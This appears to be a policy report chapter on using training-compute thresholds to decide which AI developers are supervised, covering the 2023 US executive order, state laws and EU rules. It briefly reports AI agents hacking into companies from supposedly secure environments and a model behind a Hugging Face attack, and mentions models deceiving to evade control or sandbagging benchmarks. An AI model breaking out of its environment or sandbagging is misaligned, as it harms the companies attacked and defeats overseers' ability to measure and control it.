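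Only a public agency could have all the powers in the table, but it could assign outside evaluators to do most of the testing, much as British bank supervisors can make a bank pay for an expert's report. It would then have to recruit fewer specialists at government salaries.

Creating such an agency could take years. Congress could protect existing evaluators sooner by passing a short law that bars developers from ending or reducing an evaluator's access without the government's consent. METR still could not give Anthropic orders, but it would no longer risk losing its access by publishing a finding Anthropic disliked.

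## The compute threshold in the 2023 executive order and later laws

A law on supervising AI has to specify which developers are supervised. The first American attempt to do this with training compute was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register (2023) published it under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order used compute only to decide who had to send reports. It is no longer in force, but its threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in the laws of three states.

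### The definition and the trigger

Section 3(k) of the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be applied in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could help design a pathogen met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

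A company could not easily use this definition to decide whether it owed the government a report. It could not test a model before training it, and even afterwards it might disagree with the government about how much skill at a dangerous task is too much. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, three interim figures applied:

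- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- a computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The definition in section 3(k) and the compute trigger for reporting could cover different models. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that turned out to be excellent at breaking into computer networks, the model would fit the definition, but the developer would not have had to report it. A developer who used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a harmless model would have had to report it. *Legal Considerations* explains that crossing the compute line was both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to fall under the reporting rules.

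The gap is clearest for biological models. A model trained only on DNA has not learned from broad data, so it would probably not meet the definition, yet the order set a threshold for such models a thousand times lower than the general one. The order did not explain the lower figure, but presumably a specialised model can become dangerous in its own field with far less compute than a general one.

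In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) knew of no public model trained with more than 10^26 operations as of April 2024, but knew of one biological model that seemed to exceed 10^23. The general threshold was therefore aimed at future models.

### What the cluster figure means

A cluster at the order's threshold could train a model to the 10^26 line in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

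No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent use, the time is

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

So the government would have learned from the cluster rule who could train a reportable model in about a month. The rule included a networking condition because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. A data centre with as many chips but slow connections might serve millions of customers well but be useless for training one large model.

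Smaller clusters can reach the same total if they run for longer. If each of the 16,000 chips in the earlier Llama example could do 10^15 operations per second, their combined maximum would be about 1.6 × 10^19, about a sixth of the cluster threshold. At 40 percent use, they would still reach 10^26 operations in about six months. Their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

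### What companies had to report, and under what law

A company developing or planning to develop a covered model had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training process from tampering. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights and how they were secured. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and explain what it had done about any problems. Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

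The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. But section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests, so a careful company could have had alarming results to report when a careless one had none.

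The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. It lets the president demand reports, inspect a company's records and premises, and take sworn testimony. On paper, these powers resemble a bank examiner's right to information, but they exist to help the government assess and support the defence industry. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to order a developer to fix a weakness or delay a release.

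Commerce argued in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment would come to rely on these models, so the government needed to know how many companies were building them and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. Commerce added that the government needed to prepare for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons. This is a reasonable case for collecting information, but it would be a weak justification for bank-style supervision, which also requires the power to make companies act.

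A separate part of the order, based on the president's emergency economic powers, required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreigner who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The interim test here was harder to meet, because the training run had to exceed 10^26 operations and also take place on a cluster that met the order's figures.

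### Commerce's survey and draft rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it published the draft rule, which would have made this one-off survey a regular requirement.

Every three months, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an inadequate answer, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop emailing.

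The draft also set some of the rules for measuring compute. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total would count as two operations. A cluster's speed would be measured without using the higher figures that chipmakers can quote for calculations that skip zeros. The draft raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning. However, the trigger was a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and it was unclear whether a company had to add up separate runs on the same model.

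The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that new respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as never finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

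### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, the definition and the interim thresholds. Three days later another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI.

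The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which the rules for cloud companies depended, remained in effect. A future president could therefore restore similar reporting without new legislation, though a successor could cancel it just as quickly, as happened to Biden's order after less than fifteen months.

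In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which uses classified benchmarking to identify the models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why compute makes a useful first filter

Heim wrote the paper on compute thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI and later expanded it with Leonie Koessler. It makes much the same case for the thresholds as *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. Both papers start from the link between compute and capability, but most of their arguments are practical.

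Because developers know a model's training compute in advance, a law can require them to secure the model before training begins. A thief who copies the weights on the last day of training gets nearly the whole model. If the law required strong protection only after tests showed that a model was dangerous, the protection could come too late.

Compute is also easy to measure, and someone outside the company can sometimes check the figure. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a customer rented 16,000 chips for ten weeks, and each chip could do at most 10^15 operations per second, the customer could not have used more than 9.7 × 10^25 operations. The provider could confirm, without seeing the model, its data or its code, that the customer had stayed below 10^26. The check is much weaker when a developer owns its data centres or divides the work among several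 providers.

Heim argues that compute is harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while keeping most of its abilities, but cutting training compute generally makes a model less capable if the developer's methods stay the same.

The last argument is about cost. Heim assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs $1.80 an hour to use, and calls this price optimistic. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the thresholds correspond to roughly these sums:

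| Training compute | Where the figure appears | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Biological models in the 2023 order | $125,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $12.5 million |
| 10^26 | 2023 order and state laws | $125 million |

These costs cover only the final training run, not staff or earlier experiments. Very few start-ups or universities could spend $125 million on one run, so a threshold of 10^26 excludes nearly all of them without a list of exemptions. However, a well-funded university laboratory could afford the $125,000 needed to reach the biological threshold. Heim also acknowledges that falling chip prices will gradually bring any fixed threshold within reach of smaller organisations.

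*The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends a mechanism for updating it. Heim thinks the threshold should ensure that the government can see the most capable models and act if they prove dangerous, and that many other harms are better regulated where people use AI. Neither paper treats compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is. Similarly, bank regulators use total assets to decide which banks get closer attention before anyone has judged how well those banks are run.

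The accuracy the filter needs therefore depends on what happens to the companies it selects. If a harmless model crosses the threshold and its developer has to spend a few weeks on paperwork, the mistake is tolerable. Sending twenty examiners to the wrong company would be far more wasteful. Missing a dangerous model could be serious under either regime, because a model that falls below the threshold may never get the further scrutiny meant to identify it as dangerous.

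### An abandoned California bill

California's legislature tried two ways of keeping a compute threshold from going out of date, both in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations* traces how the bill's text changed.

The version that passed the state Senate in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. As training methods improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

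The final version dropped this second test, which was designed to avoid missing dangerous models, and added a requirement that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train. The new requirement was designed to avoid burdening developers whose models had become cheap to train. It would have made little difference at first, because 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But as chips became cheaper, more and more models above the compute threshold would have fallen outside the bill.

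### The laws in force or about to take effect

The later state laws use company revenue instead of training cost. The position in early December 2026 is as follows, with the revoked order for comparison:

| Rule | Compute line | Additional test | Counts later training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biology | None | Not specified | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | The Commission can also designate models below the line | Yes, and generating synthetic data | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
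| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Yes | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The EU's compute threshold is lower than the American one, and a model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides. Under the US state laws, a developer can dispute only the compute calculation.

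All three state laws also use the compute threshold to define a frontier model, which is any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it can do. They address dangerous capabilities separately, by requiring large developers to explain how they handle "catastrophic risk". The Senate-passed text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Defining frontier models by compute alone makes the state laws easier to apply than the 2023 order, because a company never has to decide whether its model is dangerous enough to be covered. But the states did not adopt the order's lower threshold for biology, so their laws would probably not cover a specialised DNA model.

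Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York originally identified large developers by a compute test, then adopted California's $500 million revenue test in its 2026 amendments. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The revenue test splits developers into two groups. In the Illinois text, everyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and have only the lighter duties. Presumably legislators wanted to protect young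 companies, but such a start-up could easily afford to write a safety framework.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data

If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, an estimate that covers only pre-training puts the model below the American threshold. All three state laws count both stages, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The amended New York State Senate text, for example, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications".

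This wording could cause trouble for a company that makes small changes to another company's very large model, if it had to count the original developer's compute as its own. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads New York's law as excluding firms that only build on other companies' models.

The EU's broader count matters if a company runs a large model for months to generate training data for a smaller one, because the EU would add that compute to the smaller model's total. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so a developer subject to them could reasonably leave that compute out. EU and state regulators might then record quite different amounts of compute for the same model.

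### Illinois's audits, and who else the laws reach

Illinois attaches the heaviest duties to its threshold. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large developers to have annual independent audits. In the Senate-passed text, the audits start in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. These terms are stricter than those of the White House Accord, though the developer still chooses its auditor.

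Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal duties that would apply to a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if its training had used enough compute.

The laws also apply well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major one. Congress could still override the laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House was urging it to do so in March.

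Crowell & Moring also reports that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A filter that selects 200 models would be much less useful to a small team of supervisors than one that selects five. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself. The Illinois Senate-passed text lets officials only recommend changes to the legislature, in a yearly report starting in January 2029.

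## Why training compute is an unreliable guide to risk

Illinois's first yearly report on its threshold is due in January 2029, more than five years after the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations. Training methods improve so quickly that by then the same number of operations will produce a far more capable model than anyone could have trained in 2023.

### The same capability for less compute

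Developers keep finding better training data, better ways to divide compute between model size and data, and designs that learn more from each token. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) links the results of many benchmarks to put models on a single scale of capability, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of about six each year.

Suppose a capability took 10^26 FLOP to reach with the methods of late 2023. If the sixfold rate held for three years, reaching it in late 2026 would take

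10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

At the chip price Heim assumes, the cost of the run would drop from $125 million to about $580,000. The run would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months, and would end up far below both that threshold and the American one.

The rate is very uncertain. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, or falls slightly less than threefold a year. At the other extreme, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains. The differences compound quickly:

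| Compute needed for the same capability | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Late 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Late 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Late 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

The rate also depends on the size of the training run, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example from Davidson with invented numbers, designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token might save 10 percent at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

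The progress a company measures in its training methods can depend on how much compute it uses for the comparison. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company instead tried its new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, it might find that the old methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, a gain of 2.5 times.

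Experiments suggest that gains from better algorithms can be much smaller at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources of a 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had attributed to better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that work at small scale explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. The lower figures in the table are therefore probably too low for a small laboratory, which may also not know the leading companies' best methods. The direction of the trend is much less uncertain than its rate, and even the slowest column ends well below the EU's threshold.

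Not all defenders of thresholds think the number should fall over time. Heim thinks the need to adjust it isn't obvious, and notes that officials could easily change it if they had to. A fixed threshold makes sense if its purpose is to find models with capabilities nobody has seen before, since those should come from the largest training runs of the day. By the time a 2023 capability is cheap, hospitals and banks will have had years to prepare for it. Heim also criticises the AI Act for listing better hardware as a reason to change the threshold, because faster chips make 10^26 operations cheaper without making the resulting model more capable.

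This defence depends on the leading models staying above the line.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December, two co-founders of Anthropic revealed that many of its models had used less than 10^26 operations in training. One of them, chief science officer Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this was true of most Claude models released in 2026, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan added that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

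The other co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed the same thing in a social media post, describing the models as "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. The models would therefore be below the threshold even under the state laws, which count those stages.

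"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Anthropic did not list them. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who has published estimates of several companies' training compute, guessed that the exceptions are Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines of models, and probably Opus 5.5. If so, the threshold still covers the models that matter most, and Anthropic would be a frontier developer under the state laws. But many of the duties apply to particular models. For example, Anthropic would have to publish basic facts about Fable when releasing it, but not about a slightly weaker model below the threshold.

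McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This implies that the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack was trained with less compute than that. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so the claim presumably rests on someone else's information and deserves some caution. If it is right, even Illinois's unusually broad duty to report on internally used models would not have covered this one.

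*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. A state that wants to hear about such events can't assume that the models involved will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation. In November 2026 a state report went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would cover dangerous models regardless of their training compute, but they would also burden the small companies that a threshold is meant to spare.

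Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and the company may want to appear efficient, but publishing them doesn't obviously serve its interests. IT之家 reports that McCandlish accepted that doing so would put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic also supports lowering the threshold, though it believes its training is more efficient than most other developers' and so expects the change to affect it more.

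Compute matters even when training runs are small. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At Heim's price, that would pay for about 80 training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of the money presumably goes on serving customers, and some on experiments that make each run more efficient. A threshold for single training runs doesn't count either use.

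The disclosure also worries people who hope countries could agree to limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. About 8,000 chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, could reach 10^26 operations in a year, and a cluster that size is much easier to hide than one with hundreds of thousands of chips. backslashN thinks unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to be dangerous, or may be soon. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching a newer version would take more.

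### Capability from outside the main training run

Developers now get much of a model's ability from sources other than pre-training, which creates legal loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses these loopholes, mainly in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings in compute.

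**Reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model when it was released in February 2025. OpenAI reported that it scored 36.7 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, while o3-mini, a small model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scored 87.3 percent. Reinforcement learning works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is similar, since a computer can check whether an attempt to break into a test server succeeded.

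Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40 percent faster that October. Both changes came at about the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, though the timing alone isn't enough to tell how much of the acceleration these caused.

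The state laws count these operations, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. Each one may add much more of a particular skill than an operation spent on pre-training, so two models with the same total could differ greatly in their hacking ability.

**Computation at the time of use.** A model that solves a hacking problem in 1 percent of attempts sounds fairly harmless. But if it makes 300 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, its chance of succeeding at least once is

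1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 percent.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can cut training compute by about 99 percent without losing performance by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they think 100,000 to a million times as much compute per answer can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute.

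The cost of each answer limits the danger somewhat, since few criminals could afford to run such a model at scale. But a government or a large company could, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when applying thresholds. This would be hard to do in advance, because the developer can't know how much its customers will spend, and can't limit their spending if it publishes the weights.

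**Distillation** trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The teacher has already found useful patterns in its training data, so its answers can teach the student more efficiently than ordinary text does. In related techniques, a new model imitates an older one at the start of reinforcement learning, or reuses other work from earlier training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can cut the compute needed to as little as about a tenth, and say the new model may match or surpass the old one.

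The EU counts the compute that a developer uses to generate training data, but this captures little of what the student gains. Suppose a teacher has 500 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Having it write a trillion tokens for a student takes

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP.

That is about 1/300 of the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos would correct for this by multiplying the student's training compute by up to ten, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might count as 2 × 10^26. A fixed multiplier would be crude, because some students learn far more from their teachers than others.

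This loophole matters less if officials supervise companies instead of individual models. A company that distils its own largest model is already supervised because of that model. The loophole matters more when a company has no large model of its own and trains a student model on answers bought from another company's model.

**Model expansion.** A developer can train a small model, add parameters to it and continue training, instead of training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the training compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch would then need between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, so even the smallest saving would bring it under the American threshold. The state laws would probably count both stages of training, but the combined total can still be below the threshold.

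**Fine-tuning.** Under Biden's order, a developer might have argued that neither pre-training nor fine-tuning exceeded the compute threshold on its own. Legislators have done most to close this loophole, and the state laws add the two together. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which would have covered a new version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

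Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, because at about that point general performance improves by roughly 2 percent, which is statistically significant. But an average over many tasks is the wrong measure for dangerous capabilities. Their examples include Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on mathematics, which became much better at the subject with less than 10 percent extra compute. Someone could presumably do the same for hacking. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as excluding companies that only build on other companies' models. If that reading is right, a company that fine-tuned a large open-weight model for hacking might have no duties under the law.

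Heim's argument that compute is hard to manipulate holds only while a developer's methods stay the same. A developer who distils, expands or fine-tunes an existing model may use less compute without getting a worse model. Developers already use these techniques to save money, though few would choose one just to avoid having to report.

### Disagreements over the count

Even a company that wants to obey the law may be unsure how much compute it has used. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This can raise the work from 6 operations per parameter for each token to about 8. A run might total 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula, while the chips performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The repeated work doesn't improve the model, so a sensible rule would exclude it, but the state laws don't specify whether it counts.

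Numerical precision also makes training compute harder to estimate from the number of chips. The standard formula gives the same total whether chips store each number in 8 bits or 16, but chips can calculate faster with 8, so an estimate based on chips depends on which format the developer used. Nvidia's current chips typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. For Rubin, its new generation, Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4.

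Uncertainty about which number format a developer used weakens the outside check that makes compute attractive to regulators. A cloud provider that rented out 16,000 chips for ten weeks could confirm that the customer had stayed below 10^26 operations if each chip could do at most 10^15 per second. If the customer might have used a format that is twice as fast, the maximum rises to 1.9 × 10^26, and the provider can no longer confirm that the customer stayed below the threshold.

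Heim recommends that laws refer to "operations", as Biden's order did, because developers may not always train with floating-point numbers. The EU's threshold refers to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly with whole numbers could argue that some of its training compute didn't count.

It can also be unclear where one model's training ends and another's begins. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, makes three copies, and spends 3 × 10^25 on each, training one in programming, one in mathematics and one in biology. It then averages the three sets of weights into a single merged model. The merged model's training compute is 7 × 10^25 FLOP if we count the base model and one copy, or 1.3 × 10^26 if we count all three copies. Counting all three seems fairer, since the merged model benefits from each. But developers also learn from the many experiments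 they abandon, and a rule that counted every run they learned from would have no clear limit.

Companies' secrecy makes these problems worse for outsiders. Researchers used to publish their training compute, but by 2024 Heim had to rely on estimates for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained Opus 4 and its successors with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but concluded after the December disclosure that some had probably used less than 10^26. Nesov revised several assumptions at once, including the numerical format and model size, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of the old assumptions was wrong.

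A regulator with a legal right to the figures could avoid most of this guesswork, and could settle many of the definitions in a few pages of rules, as Commerce's 2024 draft began to do. Most of these disputes change a total by about a factor of two. That matters to a company just below the threshold, but it matters far less to public safety than three years of algorithmic progress, which may have increased the effective compute of a model at the threshold by a factor of 200.

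### Large models that are not dangerous

Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 may have taken about the same amount or less, yet they are far more capable. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but would not cover a much more capable model trained today with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

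As algorithms improve, the number of large but unremarkable models should grow. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and knew of none above 10^26. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's legislature was also concerned that cheaper computing could bring developers who are nowhere near the frontier under the law, so it required the state's technology department to review the law's scope every year.

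A model can also be large and specialised. A company might use an enormous amount of compute to train a video model that contains almost no information about hacking or biology. The company could ask for an exception under the EU's law but not under the state laws, though a lawyer might question whether the model is adaptable enough to count as a foundation model.

Such errors matter little if, as Heim intends, the threshold only triggers a closer look. They would matter more under Illinois's law, which requires large developers to have annual audits.

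The two kinds of error are also hard to reduce together. A lower threshold would catch more of the efficient models, but also many more old and specialised ones.

### Hooker's critique, two years later

Most of these objections are not new. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She cited small models that outperformed much larger ones from a year or two earlier.

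When Hooker wrote, nobody knew of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so defenders of the American threshold could say that it had not yet been tested. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence for Hooker's view, because there are now models on both sides of the threshold, and some that advanced the frontier fall below it.

Hooker also objected that many techniques that greatly improve a model are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos). This is still a fair description of computation at the time of use. It is less true of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which count toward the thresholds in the state laws of 2025 and 2026. Better drafting can therefore answer part of the critique, though counting the operations doesn't reveal what the model learned from them.

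Hooker's broader doubt that bigger models are better has less support. Developers keep buying compute as fast as they can, and if Nesov is right, Anthropic's most capable models are also the ones that used the most compute. Within one company and one generation of methods, more compute still usually produces a better model. Compute is much less reliable for comparing models across companies or across years, and a fixed legal threshold depends on both comparisons.

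## Other ways to decide whom to supervise

Bank regulators must pick a few dangerous firms out of thousands, a problem similar to the one compute thresholds are meant to solve. They have tried choosing firms by a single number, by a score built from many numbers, and by case-by-case judgement.

### How bank regulators draw the line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, set stricter standards, including stress tests and resolution plans, for any bank holding company with at least $50 billion of assets. Anyone could look up a bank's assets, and a growing bank could tell years ahead that it would reach the threshold. But because the threshold counted only assets, a $55 billion bank that took local deposits and made ordinary loans faced stricter standards than a $45 billion bank with a much riskier business. The threshold also gave banks a reason to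 stop growing, and New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years.

Because the threshold was in the statute, only Congress could change it. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. This relieved many ordinary regional banks of expensive duties, but it also reduced supervision of Silicon Valley Bank while the bank was growing fastest.

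Regulators use a score to identify banks that matter to the whole world economy. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced it in 2011. The score has five equally weighted parts: size, interconnection (how much the bank owes other financial firms and they owe it), substitutability (how hard it would be to replace the bank's services, such as payments), complexity, and cross-border activity. Each part is the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent.

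Suppose a bank accounts for 3 percent of the sample's size, 2 percent of its interconnection, 4 percent of its hard-to-replace services, 1 percent of its complexity and 2 percent of its cross-border activity. Its score is

(300 + 200 + 400 + 100 + 200) ÷ 5 = 240.

A score of 130 makes a bank globally important and requires it to hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. At 230, the requirement rises to 1.5 percent. If a bank with $700 billion of risk-weighted assets cut its complexity score from 100 to 40, and its overall score fell from above 230 to 228 as a result, it would need $3.5 billion less capital.

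Some large banks respond to this incentive. Researchers at the Fed and the European Central Bank found that they shrink activities such as derivatives trading towards the end of the year, when regulators take the measurements. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead. The score also has the same weakness as Mehta's formula for AI systems. It is relative, so no bank's score would change if every bank became twice as complex.

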